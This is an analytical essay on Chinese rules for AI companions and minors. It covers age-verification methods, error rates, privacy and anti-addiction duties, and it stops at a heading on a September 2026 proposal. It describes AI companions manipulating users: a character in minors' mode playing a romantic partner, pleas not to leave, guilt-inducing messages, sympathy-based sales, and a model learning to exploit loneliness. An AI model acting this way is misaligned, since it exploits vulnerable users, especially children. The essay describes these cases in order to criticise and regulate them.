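In the neutral assistant case, a teenager names an ordinary assistant Xiaoyu and calls it his girlfriend, although the company offered no such role. A strict belief test would classify the relationship as intimate as soon as he thought of it that way, while a role test based only on the assistant's profile would never do so. Both results are hard to defend, so the classification should depend on how the assistant responds.

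If a user writes "good night, wife" and the digital human replies with a plain "good night", the intimacy is one-sided. If it calls him "husband", says it missed him and stores the relationship in its memory, it is playing the role of his wife. The company is then providing a virtual partner, even though the user proposed the role.

Beijing News found an example in August, a month after the companion rules took effect. In an app's minors' mode, the home page offered stories about making desserts and a "genius inventor", among other subjects. When the reporter addressed the female character in the inventor story as a lover, she resisted a little, then acted coy and called the reporter "husband". This was one character in one app, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a character can act as a romantic partner even when the app lists no romantic roles.

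If a teenager asks an AI character to be his girlfriend, the character should refuse each time. It could say that it's an AI and can't be his girlfriend, then go back to talking about his homework or his bad day. It should also leave "girlfriend" out of its stored memory so that the role doesn't return in later conversations. The tone matters too, because a refusal may upset a teenager who has just declared his love, and the provider's duty to respond to extreme distress could then apply.

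## How a service can tell that a user is a minor

Under the proposed ban, an AI companion could call a 25-year-old user "husband" but would have to refuse a 15-year-old who asked for the same thing. The provider can't see its users, so it would have to work out who is under 18 from their accounts, their messages and perhaps their phone numbers.

### No age check in the digital human draft

The digital human draft doesn't appear to say how a service should find out whether a user is a minor. Digital Policy Alert files the draft under "age verification requirement", but its description mentions only the prohibitions and the parental consent for modelling a child under 14. 中国之声's report closely follows the Chinese wording of the clause on minors and mentions no age check. 黄 cites the draft's duties by article and doesn't list an age check either, though that commentary is for retailers, who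 have less reason to look for one.

The draft mentions identity checks, but for purposes other than identifying minors. Ma lists "dynamic identity verification" among the responses to illegal activity, where it comes after a breach and doesn't apply to every new user. The ban on using virtual humans to bypass identity checks, which GDN Online also reports, protects checks that other rules require but adds no new ones.

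Summaries can miss a short clause, but lawyers who advise companies would be unlikely to leave out a duty to verify every user's age, which would be one of the most expensive in the draft. The tracker's label is probably an inference from the ban, since a provider can't withhold a service from minors without some way of recognising them. But the ban alone doesn't require the provider to check identity cards instead of asking for a birthday, or to hear complaints from adults it mistakes for minors.

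The gap matters little for AI partners, because the companion rules have their own procedure. It matters more for a human performer who plays a virtual girlfriend behind an animated face, since those rules probably don't cover her. Liu Xiaochun, the director of the Beijing internet law centre, writes in *从限制到调控* (2025) that game companies have to check identity card numbers, while short-video and livestreaming platforms usually require only a phone number. The draft would extend the ban to livestreams by such performers without requiring a stronger identity check.

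A draft Beijing standard for virtual digital humans, 北京市市场监督管理局's *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*, would require a minors' mode for digital humans that minors use in teaching and social apps, but it similarly gives no method for recognising a minor. Its real-name check applies to the digital human's account, so it would identify whoever runs the digital human, not the audience.

### Articles 12 and 14 of the companion rules

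Under Article 12 of the companion rules, as translated by シティユーワ法律事務所, the provider makes a service agreement with each user and asks for the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact. The article doesn't require the provider to check the answers, so a 14-year-old can enter 2001 as a birth year and give a classmate's number as the contact. Adults have to name a contact too, so the contact reveals little about the user's age. It is mainly useful if the provider later finds a threat to the user's life and has to call someone.

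Article 14 requires the provider to take effective measures to identify users who are minors, while protecting privacy and personal information. When it identifies a minor, it must switch the service to minors' mode, a restricted version with time limits and parental controls, or take other measures under national rules. It must also offer a way to appeal, and Article 21 requires a clear procedure and a deadline for the reply.

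The rules don't define "effective". Latham & Watkins summarise the duty as "mandatory age verification mechanisms", but their more detailed table lists age verification only as an example of what a provider could do. The rules require a result but let the company choose the method. Regulators can judge that choice through the security assessment, which must cover the age distribution of users and the protections for minors. They are likely to question a company that reports almost no minors if its characters regularly discuss homework with users.

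Switching a user to minors' mode isn't always enough to comply with the ban. If a provider discovers that a user who has had an AI husband for six months is 16, it must not carry over the husband character or its stored memories to the restricted version.

Article 14 also leaves unclear whether a provider breaks the rules each time it fails to identify a minor. It bans virtual intimate relationships for minors and makes no exception for providers that didn't know a user's age. Yet it requires only effective measures, and no measure identifies every minor. The two sentences are most consistent if a provider with a sound system is not at fault for every minor it misses, but the text doesn't guarantee this reading.

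The State Council's September proposal is more detailed. Article 6 would require providers to combine several methods, including identity documents, the national online identity service, one-time face checks that store no image, and behaviour recognition. Article 9 would forbid providers to offer the banned services to anyone they have verified or identified as a minor, and would require them to lift restrictions promptly when a user's appeal proves justified. This wording slightly supports the lenient reading because it limits the duty to users the provider has recognised as minors, but the ban in Article 4 has no such limit.

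### An industry guideline with four methods

Companies had a list of methods for identifying minors before the companion rules existed in draft. The Cyber Security Association of China published *Guidelines for providing generative artificial intelligence services to minors* (2025), numbered T/CSAC 023-2025, on 31 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 December. MiniMax, whose group runs Xingye, helped to draft it, as did a subsidiary of ByteDance, whose group runs Maoxiang. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the police ministry also helped, and Liu is among the named drafters.

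The guideline advises providers to set up a reasonable and effective identity mechanism and offers four ways to do it:

- real-name registration with a phone number or identity card number;
- the state's electronic identity system for minors, in the case of online games;
- a direct question about the user's birth date or age group, or simply whether the user is a minor;
- automated analysis, within the limits of personal information protection.

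The guideline is an association standard, so companies don't have to follow it, and the Chinese verb in this passage (*yi*, 宜) marks a recommendation. It doesn't rank the methods or set an accuracy target, so a provider could technically follow it with a single pop-up that asks for a birth year. That would hardly count as "effective" under Article 14 for a service where teenagers have a strong reason to pose as adults.

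### Stated age and phone numbers

The cheapest method is to ask users their age. The app asks for a birth date at registration, calculates the age and opens the matching version, but it doesn't verify the date. This method is the best for privacy because it collects very little data. It works for children who don't mind the restricted version or haven't thought about the consequences of their answer, but fails with any child who wants to appear older. A provider can make lying slightly harder by asking for the full date before explaining what the answer unlocks, and by not letting a user who has just entered 2012 as their birth year go back and try 2002.

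A phone number does not establish a user's age, even though Chinese carriers register each number under a real name. Entering a code that the app sends by text message shows only that the user can read messages sent to that number. Even if the carrier supplies the age on file, that age is the subscriber's, and the subscriber may not be the person holding the phone.

Liu calls this "weak" real-name verification and says that children most commonly register with a number in a parent's name. The check then returns the parent's age, even when it works as designed. It is also less private than asking for a birth date, because a phone number links the account to a person and often to that person's accounts elsewhere.

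The September proposal addresses part of this problem. Under Article 6, a legal representative would obtain the SIM card for a minor without full legal capacity, and the carrier would have to register the minor as the actual user. A provider with access to that record would get information about the child instead of the parent. But families could still hand down a phone with its old number, and a teenager could still borrow a phone to receive the verification code.

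### Identity cards and the national identity service

The number on a Chinese identity card contains the holder's date of birth. A user enters a name and number, and the provider checks that they match in an official database and calculates the cardholder's age from the number. This confirms that the cardholder exists and how old they are, but not that the user is the cardholder, and many children can get hold of a parent's card.

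A face match closes that gap. The user looks into the camera, perhaps blinking or turning their head to show that it isn't a photograph, and software compares the face with the official picture. A match is good evidence that the cardholder was in front of the camera at that moment, but not that the cardholder is the one who uses the service afterwards. A grandfather can pass the check and give the phone back to his grandchild, because he wants to help or because he doesn't know what the check unlocks.

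Somebody could also try to fool the camera with a moving copy of an adult's face. The draft's ban on using virtual humans to bypass identity checks would forbid a teenager from using such a copy to pass as an adult and gain access to a digital human. Whoever runs the face check would still have to provide the technical defence.

Face matching collects the most dangerous data of the methods listed here, because a user can't change a leaked face the way they can change a leaked password. Liu reports that some game platforms ask for a face scan only after their software has flagged an account, and that fear of leaks has kept the practice from spreading widely even among games. Under the September proposal's "non-stored" check, the provider would compare the face once and keep no image, presumably keeping only the result.

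The national online identity service shifts much of this work to the state. Under rules in force since July 2025, people can choose to register once with an identity document and a face check, and receive an online number and certificate. The service can then verify a user's identity for an app without passing on their name and card number. Parents apply for children under 14, and older minors apply under a guardian's supervision.

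For a companion app, the ideal reply would be "over 18" or "under 18". The company could then refuse to offer a teenager a virtual relationship without learning the teenager's name, and a data leak at the company would expose less. However, a central service could, in principle, record that a person had signed up for an AI companion. The service is also voluntary for individuals, so a provider needs another method for everyone who hasn't registered. An adult's certificate on a shared phone also causes the same problem as an adult's SIM card.

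### Inference from behaviour

Software can estimate a user's age from how they use the service. Signs of a minor might include being active after school but not during lessons, complaining about a class teacher, asking for help with fractions and spending small amounts of money. A model turns such signals into a score, and the service treats an account that scores above a chosen threshold as a suspected minor's. Users don't have to show a document at this stage.

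Liu argues that AI services can identify minors better than other apps can. A video platform records which clips someone watches, but a chatbot receives long, personal messages, and she expects it to build an accurate profile from them at little extra cost. Under her proposal, the provider would first obtain the user's valid authorisation and then score how closely the account resembles a minor's. If the resemblance were close, the provider would turn on the protections. A user who objected could submit stronger proof, such as a face check or a photograph of themselves holding an identity card.

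The score is a probability, so it doesn't prove a particular user's age. A primary school teacher who chats about lesson plans may look like a pupil, and a well-read 17-year-old may look like a 22-year-old student. A new account has no history, so the first romantic conversation could end before the software has enough data to estimate the user's age. The exact legal cutoff is a further problem because behaviour doesn't change abruptly at 18. Software can use behaviour to tell most 12-year-olds from most 40-year-olds, but it can't reliably tell users who are almost 18 from those who have just turned 18.

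Liu offers no measurements to support her optimism about chatbots, and she concedes that smaller companies in particular may misjudge users. The stronger argument for inference is that it is the only method that continues after registration, so it can detect when a different person starts typing.

### A child on a parent's account

Suppose a mother registers with a companion app in her own name and passes a face match. Her 13-year-old son then finds the app on the family tablet and starts a romance with one of the characters. The account's documents are genuine, but they are his mother's, so they don't show that the user is a child.

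| Method | Teenager posing as an adult on a new account | Son on his mother's account |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | Fails | Fails |
| Phone number | Fails if the number is in a parent's name | Fails |
| Identity card number alone | Fails if the teenager knows an adult's details | Fails |
| Identity card with face match | Works unless an adult helps | Fails unless the app repeats the check |
| National online identity | Works unless the teenager has access to an adult's certificate | Fails unless the app asks for a new check |
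| Behaviour | May work after some time | May work if the son writes most of the messages |

A service may correctly detect a minor and later have to reverse its decision. Suppose a boy uses his mother's account on a tablet, and the software notices his homework and bedtime and switches the account to minors' mode. His mother finds her own conversations gone, appeals and passes another face check. The provider, which has to respond to justified appeals, restores the account, and the boy uses it again that evening. The appeal process confirmed only that the account belonged to his mother, but the ban depends on who is using it.

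A provider could reduce the problem with separate profiles for family members, or with a quick face check each time someone opens a romantic character. Checking every time would be tiresome for adults and involve many more scans. A sensible compromise is to repeat the check only when behaviour on a verified account changes sharply.

The phone or tablet can also help. The 2025 guideline recommends that devices, apps and app stores share the minors' mode setting, so that a parent can turn it on once instead of in every app. The September proposal would require device makers to include such a link and a check before anyone can leave the mode. This works well when a child has their own phone, but with a shared tablet, someone has to remember to change the setting whenever the tablet changes hands. Liu says that many parents don't know minors' mode well and have little enthusiasm for managing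 it.

### How errors add up

Neither the guideline's passage on identity nor Liu's paper gives error rates for any method. A hypothetical example shows why these rates matter. A service has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are minors, and its software detects 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

Suppose a service has 100,000 users who are minors and 900,000 who are adults. If its software flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it catches 90,000 minors, misses 10,000, and flags 45,000 adults by mistake. A third of the 135,000 people it flags are therefore adults. The share is this high despite the 5% error rate because the service has nine times as many adults as minors.

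The next table changes the assumptions. All its figures are equally illustrative.

| Assumptions | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Share of adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Only 2% of users are minors | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| Lower threshold: 95% of minors detected, 10% of adults flagged | 95,000 | 5,000 | 90,000 | 49% |
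| Higher threshold: 80% of minors detected, 1% of adults flagged | 80,000 | 20,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

The second row shows that if a service has few minors, most of the users it restricts will be adults, even if its software is just as accurate. The last two rows show the tradeoff in setting the threshold. In this example, a provider has to restrict twice as many adults to halve the number of minors it misses. Article 14 doesn't specify how providers should balance missing minors against restricting adults.

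If the software mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult loses access to something legal. That could hurt a good deal for someone who has talked to the same AI wife for two years, and the adults most attached to a companion have the most to lose. A minor whom the software misses keeps access to a relationship that the law forbids.

The right to appeal makes a second stage possible. Suppose the provider in the first example invites all 135,000 flagged users to prove their age with a face match. If 80% of the 45,000 adults do so, 36,000 regain full access and 9,000 stay restricted because they refuse or can't complete the check. If 5% of the 90,000 minors persuade an adult to help, 4,500 regain full access, and the number of minors with full access rises from 10,000 to 14,500. The remaining 865,000 users don't need a face match. Two stages therefore intrude less on privacy than a face match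 for everyone, although the burden falls on adults who were flagged because they write like teenagers.

### The age lines at 14 and 18

The ban on virtual partners and relatives covers users under 18. A second age threshold, 14, determines who has to consent, and it works differently in the two texts.

The age threshold of 14 applies to the user in the companion rules, but in the digital human draft it applies to the person whose data are used to create the digital human. Article 17 of the companion rules requires consent before a provider processes the personal information of a child under 14, in addition to the guardian's consent to the service itself.

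| Person's age | Use of a virtual partner | Use of another AI companion | Use of the person's likeness for a digital human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | No | With a guardian's consent | With a parent's or guardian's separate consent |
| 14 to 17 | No | Yes, in minors' mode | With the person's own separate consent if the data are sensitive |
| 18 or over | Yes | Yes | With the person's own separate consent if the data are sensitive |

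The user and the person a digital human is modeled on are often different people. If a father has an animated storyteller made from photographs of his 12-year-old daughter, the draft's consent duty applies even if only he watches it. If a 16-year-old talks to a virtual boyfriend with the face of a 30-year-old actor, the relationship is still unlawful even though the actor's consent makes the use of the face lawful.

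The last column's entry for a 15-year-old's face follows from the draft's general rule on sensitive information, which doesn't mention parents. A company that wanted to sell the resulting digital human would still be wise to involve the parents, since minors in China generally have limited capacity to make contracts.

Having two age thresholds makes identification harder. A provider that knows only that a user is under 18 can block a virtual partner, but can't tell whether the user is 13 and needs a parent's consent or 15 and doesn't. It is hard to tell a 13-year-old from a 15-year-old by their behaviour. Checking an identity document would settle the question, but the provider would have to collect more information about a child.

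The provider also has to establish that the consenting adult is the child's guardian. It could send the request to the contact from the registration form, but the child may have chosen that contact, and a 12-year-old with two phone numbers could approve the request alone. A household register would prove the family relationship but also give the provider details of everyone else in the household. The companion rules don't specify how much proof is enough.

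The September proposal would add another age limit by requiring providers to offer certain services, including AI that may affect users' cognition, to those under 16 only through minors' mode. The 2025 guideline advises against generative AI in dedicated talking devices for children under 8. A company that makes both an app and a plush toy might have to apply four age limits, which a single yes-or-no check would not cover.

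### Liu's critique of minors' mode

Children lie about their age mainly because minors' mode offers them so little, and better technology would not change that. Liu describes the usual minors' mode as "isolation plus restriction", in which the platform separates children from other users and then limits their time, content and functions. Often so little is left that a child placed in this mode either leaves the service or opens another account. She says that large numbers of minors therefore go online as adults, and compares many minors' modes to vases that companies display for the regulator.

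She also blames parents and platforms. Parents may not know the mode exists, or may find it a nuisance to manage. Platforms gain little from recognising minors, since they have to pay for the software, annoy adults it flags by mistake and take on new risks under privacy law. Few children use the mode, so companies have no reason to make it something more children would want to use.

央视新闻's *未成年人网络保护新规公开征求意见 25条细则织密制度之网* (2026) quotes another law scholar, Yuan Ningning (苑宁宁) of China University of Political Science and Law, who agrees that parents and children have mostly decided for themselves whether to use the mode. Yuan expects the September proposal to change this by requiring platforms to switch users to the mode once they recognise them as minors. Compulsory switching would solve the problem of parents who do nothing, but it would give reluctant teenagers even more reason to avoid being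 recognised.

Liu proposes a "modulatory" approach, in which an AI service would adjust its answers to each user instead of putting all minors in one closed area. It would steer away from particular dangers and offer good material that suits the child's interests. Parents would receive a general report, not the raw conversations. Liu suggests that if children hardly noticed the protections, they would have less reason to escape them, and companies would have a commercial reason to keep them in place.

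This is a plausible account of the incentives, though she supports it with legal analysis and earlier commentary, not with counts of how many minors pose as adults. It fits some risks better than others. An AI can quietly change the subject when a child asks about something dangerous, but a teenager who asks it to be their girlfriend will notice if it declines. The paper appeared before the proposed ban, which would restrict these relationships completely. Good minors' modes could persuade children who want stories, games or help with homework to give their real age, but a teenager who wants a virtual partner would still have good reason to lie.

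### Privacy and its conditions

Age checks raise a privacy objection because a provider has to check every user to find out which ones are minors. This is unusually sensitive in a companion service, where adults tell the characters about their marriages, illnesses and sexual wishes, partly because no one they know is listening. An identity check links a legal name to those conversations, and inference from behaviour uses the conversations themselves as evidence of age.

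Defenders can point out that the companion rules make identification conditional on protecting privacy and personal information. Article 16 requires encryption and access controls, lets users delete their chat records, and forbids passing interaction data to third parties without clear consent or a legal basis. Article 17 requires compliance audits of how services handle minors' data. The 2025 guideline tells providers not to collect unnecessary personal information and not to refuse basic functions to minors who withhold it.

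These conditions answer the objection's concerns about careless storage and resale, but they don't specify how much a provider may collect. The companion rules don't forbid a face match for every user, require a provider to try a less intrusive method first, or set a deadline for deleting the evidence of someone's age. The September proposal's face check without storage is a more concrete safeguard than anything in Article 14. A provider could adopt it voluntarily now, keeping only the result and storing it separately from the conversations.

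Some of the privacy conditions also make it harder to infer a user's age. For example, a provider needs separate consent before it trains models on sensitive interaction data. Chinese law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, so the conversations most useful for training software to recognise a young child are among the hardest to use. A 12-year-old who is posing as an adult will not provide a parent's consent.

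Liu identifies a related conflict. The provider needs a guardian's consent to process a young child's data, but it has to process the data to discover that the user is a young child. If it does so before getting consent, it may break the law that protects children's data.

Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which the guideline reprints in an appendix, allows processing without consent where this is necessary to fulfil a legal duty. Article 14 of the companion rules creates a duty to identify minors, so services may be able to check ages without consent. It is doubtful that this extends to children under 14, because the companion rules require a guardian's consent for processing their data and make no exception for age checks. It is also hard to show that scanning private messages is necessary if a document check would be enough.

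Liu therefore wants legislators to add an explicit exception to the consent rules so that companies can identify and protect minors. Companies could use the resulting profiles only for that purpose, with regular evaluation and strict action against those who exploit them. This would remove the contradiction, but it would also let a provider analyse a child's most private conversations before any parent knew about the app. The exception would be easier to accept if the provider had to discard the analysis as soon as it had determined whether the user was a minor, and could not use it to recommend characters.

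## What a ban on inducing addiction requires

A provider that knows a user is 15 may still offer an AI friend, storyteller or study partner. The ban on inducing addiction applies to these services too, even though they involve no virtual lover or relative. Neither the digital human draft nor the companion rules define addiction or inducement, though the companion rules add several concrete duties.

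### Heavy use, dependence, addiction and inducement

*Heavy use* means spending a lot of time on an app. A girl who spends five hours on a Sunday in an interactive story has used the app heavily, but she may forget about it on Monday.

*Emotional dependence* means needing an AI friend. A boy may talk to one for only 20 minutes a night but be unable to calm down or sleep without it.

*Addiction* usually means that someone has lost control over a habit and continues despite the harm. The World Health Organization defines gaming disorder as impaired control over gaming, giving it priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences, normally for at least a year. The Chinese texts use *chenmi* (沉迷), an everyday word for being too absorbed in something, rather than the clinical term *chengyin* (成瘾), so a regulator probably doesn't need a doctor's diagnosis to apply the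 ban.

*Inducement* is something the provider does. A child can become addicted to an app even if its provider did nothing to encourage addiction, and a provider can try to make children addicted without succeeding.

| | Digital human draft | Companion rules | State Council proposal of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Not forbidden | Not forbidden, but leads to reminders | Not forbidden |
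| Emotional dependence | Not named in the clause on minors | Inducing it is forbidden for users of any age | Algorithms that induce it in minors are forbidden |
| Addiction | Inducing it in minors is forbidden | Inducing it is forbidden for users of any age | Services and algorithms that induce it in minors are forbidden |

A companion that never says anything obscene or dangerous can still break China's companion rules. If a user becomes dependent without any inducement, the provider has to warn the user, but the dependence alone isn't a breach. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* is therefore right that the rules cover more than what a chatbot says, but it slightly overstates their scope when it describes their target as emotional dependency itself.

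In the Chinese text of Article 8 that 郭 reproduces, a single item covers excessively pleasing users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. It is unclear whether each of these is a separate offence or whether a regulator must also show the damage. シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation reads more like a sequence in which the provider makes users dependent by flattering them, and this harms their relationships.

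On that reading, a company could defend itself by showing that a boy who talks to its AI friend every night still plays football with his classmates. The digital human draft would rule out this defence, because its clause on minors forbids inducing addiction without mentioning relationships. That might be a more useful addition than its second ban on virtual partners. But the draft and the companion rules differ less than this suggests, because Article 10 of the companion rules forbids certain aims even if no one has been harmed.

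### What would prove inducement

Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence. A regulator could look for such a goal in planning documents, staff bonuses or the scores used to train the model. For example, a product team bonus that depends on how many minutes teenagers chat after midnight would be fairly clear evidence.

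A company that wanted to make children dependent would probably write "increase retention" in its plans, but companies also fix crashes and improve stories to increase retention. The law dean Chen Liang told Xinhua that he expects the rules to shift companies away from maximising immersion and engagement. But Article 10 doesn't ban engagement targets themselves, so a regulator would have to show what a particular target led the company to do.

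A provider may also have no goal of inducing addiction. Suppose a company trains its model to produce replies that users rate highly, and the model learns to keep people talking with sad replies, though nobody at the company decided to exploit loneliness. Article 8 still seems to cover this, since it concerns what the service does, but "induce" suggests some direction by the provider. The company's position would be much weaker if its staff noticed the pattern and left it in place.

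An app's features are easier to inspect than its developer's intentions. For example, an official can say goodbye to a character and see whether it begs the user to stay. But some of the most absorbing features are also the product's main attractions. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults are prone to attachment because AI is always available, endlessly patient and always compliant. A rule that treated patience as inducement would ban almost every AI companion, so inducement has to mean more than being pleasant to talk to.

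Article 23 of the companion rules requires security assessments to include usage time, so the authorities may learn that many teenagers chat for three hours a day. Usage data cannot show why they chat that much, and those teenagers might have been lonely before they found the app.

A comparison between two versions of the app is much better evidence. Suppose a company randomly divides 20,000 teenage users into two equal groups and sends "I miss you" messages to only one group. After a month, 900 users in that group chat for more than three hours a day, compared with 600 in the other. The messages probably account for the extra 300. A regulator who saw only the total of 1,500 heavy users could greatly overestimate the messages' effect, because many teenagers use the app heavily without them.

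Companies routinely run such experiments. Article 23 doesn't list them among the things an assessment must cover, but its final item allows for other important matters. Asking companies for these experiments would be one of the more useful things a provincial regulator could do.

The most workable reading is that a company induces addiction when it uses a feature that it knows, or could easily find out, makes stopping harder. A stated goal of inducing addiction would be enough on its own to violate Article 10. Heavy use alone would not violate either article, but it should prompt the provider to look for a cause. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute says in 郭's report that supporting standards are still to come, and these could include such a test.

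董 and 汪 object that the companion rules identify vulnerable groups by too simple a standard, and propose also considering a person's mental state. A cheerful 17-year-old gets a minors' mode but a depressed 19-year-old does not, even though the 19-year-old may be easier to draw into dependence.

### Two reminders with different triggers

Article 18 of the companion rules requires providers to give two kinds of reminder. When a provider finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must display a pop-up or similarly prominent notice that the content comes from an AI service. Each time any user's continuous use passes two hours, the provider must also remind the user of the time, in the conversation or in a pop-up.

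Latham & Watkins's table of duties lists the two-hour reminder among the things a provider must do when a user shows signs of dependence. Xinhua and シティユーワ法律事務所's translation treat the reminder as a separate duty. Someone who chats for five hours one afternoon and shows no sign of dependence should get two reminders, after two hours and after four, but would get none under Latham & Watkins's reading.

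The reminder after two hours of continuous use is easy to program, but a teenager can use a service heavily without triggering it. One who chats for 110 minutes before lunch, 110 minutes in the afternoon and 110 minutes in the evening spends five and a half hours chatting and gets no reminder, while a classmate who chats once for 125 minutes gets one.

Article 18 doesn't say how long a break must last before the clock resets. If closing the app for a few seconds is enough, the duty means very little. A provider could instead pause the clock during short breaks, so that three 110-minute sessions five minutes apart would produce two reminders. It could also count total use over the day, which the rules neither require nor prevent.

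The idea of continuous use applies especially poorly to text companions. A girl who messages her AI friend every ten minutes from breakfast to bedtime may never have a long session, even though she has used it throughout the day.

Her use could trigger the dependence pop-up, which has no time threshold. But the rules don't list signs of dependence, so the provider has to choose them. Plausible signs include chatting through the night, coming straight back after a time limit ends, and sending messages such as "you're the only one I talk to". A provider can't avoid the duty by not looking for these signs, because Article 10 requires it to be able to warn users about excessive dependence.

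The notice required by Article 18 only has to say that the content is AI-generated. The app doesn't have to end the conversation, suggest calling a friend or limit the next session. A provider that wanted the notice to work would probably have to do more than the article requires.

### Leaving, and the controls in minors' mode

Article 19 requires providers to give all users, adults as well as children, a convenient way to exit. If a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not continue the interaction to keep the user there.

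Pressing an exit button makes the user's wish to leave clear, but ordinary language can be ambiguous. "I'm going to bed" is probably a request to leave, while "let's get out of here" may be a line in an adventure story. When the user's meaning is unclear, the software could show an exit button without having the character ask another question. One "good night" from the character should be harmless, but adding "but first tell me whether you still like me" restarts the conversation.

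Article 14 adds parental controls for minors. The minors' mode must offer time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. A mother who finds her son talks mainly to one AI "best friend" could block that character and leave his history tutor available.

The rules require the provider to offer the settings but don't specify a number of minutes, a bedtime or a maximum amount of money. If a parent never opens the settings, the child may be left with whatever default the company has chosen. A default of four hours a day would technically be a time limit, but the company would struggle to explain how it protected a nine-year-old.

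Blocking one character also does little if the app lets a child create another with the same voice and personality under a new name within minutes. The provider could extend the block to close copies, or notify the parent when the child makes one.

### Streaks, gifts, messages and pleas

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a companion app with an animated AI friend called Xiaolu. The ban on virtual partners doesn't prohibit this friendship, but Xiaolu's design is legal only if it complies with the rules on dependence, manipulation and exit.

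A streak counts the days in a row on which the user talks to Xiaolu. The count alone is a weak case of inducement, because language apps use the same device to encourage practice. The case is stronger if, after a missed day, Xiaolu's "trust level” falls by a tenth and her face looks hurt the next morning, because the app is then using the friendship to make absence unpleasant. A company could keep the count and remove the penalty.

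Paid gifts also involve other provisions. If the boy buys Xiaolu a virtual bunch of flowers and she thanks him, the expense may be the only problem. But if she first says that nobody cares enough to give her anything, she is using his sympathy to sell him something. Article 8 bans emotional manipulation regardless of the amount spent, and the digital human draft's proposed ban on inducing minors to overspend could also apply. A parent's spending limit reduces the damage but doesn't make the sales pitch lawful.

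The companion rules don't specifically ban messages that prompt an absent user to return. "Your story has a new chapter" is an ordinary notification, but "It's been two days, did I do something wrong?" gives the boy a reason to feel guilty and come back, which is much closer to inducing dependence. If he types the exit keyword at 11 p.m. and Xiaolu writes again two minutes later, the provider has arguably continued the interaction that Article 19 required it to stop. The same message the next afternoon would be hard to challenge under that article.

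Pleas not to leave are the easiest case. If Xiaolu answers "goodbye" with "please stay, I'm frightened on my own", the app is obstructing the exit. An animated companion can do this without words, by starting to cry when the user's finger moves towards the exit button. Article 19 names continued interaction as one way of obstructing an exit and also covers similar methods, so silent crying could count too.

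段 and colleagues describe human-like inducement as the core risk that the companion rules address, and these four features show why the phrase is useful. A shopping app can message a user who has been away for two days, but the user would be unlikely to believe a message saying the app had been lonely.

The digital human draft would matter more if a human performer controlled Xiaolu. The companion rules probably wouldn't apply, so the performer would have no duty to let a teenage viewer leave promptly (Article 19) or to mention the time (Article 18). The draft would still forbid the performer from inducing addiction in minors and, on 黄's reading, require the performer to display anti-addiction prompts. A performer who says "don't go yet" to 3,000 viewers could be in breach, but almost every livestreamer says something similar, and the draft gives no test for when it becomes inducement.

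### What happened with limits on gaming

China has long tried to prevent addiction by limiting children's time, mostly in online games. From 2007, games had to reduce minors' in-game rewards after three hours of play and end them after five. In November 2019 the national press and publication regulator replaced this disincentive with fixed limits for minors of 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The rules also capped monthly spending at 200 yuan for players aged 8 to 15 and 400 yuan for those aged 16 and 17.

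Since September 2021, companies have been able to offer minors online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. In a week without a holiday, the maximum playing time fell from ten and a half hours to three.

Unlike the two-hour reminder, these limits apply to total use over the day and stop the service. Under the 2019 rules, the teenager with three 110-minute sessions would have had to stop 90 minutes into the first.

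The best-known test of the policy found no sign that it had worked. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (David Zendle, Catherine Flick and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) compared play in China before and after the November 2019 limits. The records came from Unity, whose software many games run on, and covered more than 7 billion hours of play on over 2 billion accounts. The researchers counted play as heavy if it reached roughly four hours a day, six days a week.

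After the limits began, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before. The researchers had decided in advance to disregard any change smaller than twofold, so they did not consider this increase meaningful. A further analysis of the 2021 limits didn't change their conclusion.

The study is good evidence against a dramatic fall in heavy gaming as a whole, but weak evidence about children, because the records didn't show players' ages. If minors held 10% of the heavily used accounts, stopping every one of them would have reduced heavy play by only 10%, and growth among adults could have hidden the drop. The study also covers only games that sent data to Unity, so it can't show how strictly China's largest publishers applied the rules.

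By contrast, Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. This suggests that a company can enforce a limit on accounts it recognises as minors'. But if a boy switched to his grandfather's account, his hours would be counted as an adult's, so the drop doesn't show how many children stopped playing and how many switched accounts.

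In November 2022 the game committee of the China Audio-Video and Digital Publishing Association reported survey results showing that more than 75% of young players played for less than three hours a week, and said that gaming addiction among minors was "basically" solved. The legal maximum in an ordinary week was three hours, so up to a quarter of young players reached or exceeded it. Those who exceeded it had presumably found another account or a game outside the system. The committee represents the industry that had to comply, so it had an interest in declaring success.

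The evidence suggests that fixed limits reduce play on recognised accounts and that an unknown share of that play moves elsewhere. None of these figures measures addiction. A child who plays for three hours a week may still be preoccupied with the game, and a child who quits may spend the time on short videos instead.

The same kind of evasion already occurs on companion apps. The ninth-grade girl whom Beijing News interviewed in August had used one app for two years and nine months and had four accounts, three registered to an adult and one to a minor. She explained that the adult mode had no time limit. One case can't establish how common this is, but her reason is the one to expect given the gaming limits.

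Companions may be harder to limit than games in another respect. Ending a game at 9 p.m. does little harm, but a child may be telling an AI friend about being bullied, and a hard stop would cut off the conversation when the child most wanted it. A better limit might give ten minutes' warning, let the child finish, and keep crisis help available afterwards.

In *移动互联网未成年人模式发展定位、存在问题与创新路径* (2026), 方, 吴 and 杨 of Beijing Normal University criticize minors' modes much as Liu does. They describe the original mode as an anti-addiction "version 1.0" and want later versions to give children better content, some say in the design, and more functions as they grow older. None of this would help a provider decide how long a 12-year-old should talk to an AI.

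### The September 2026 proposal

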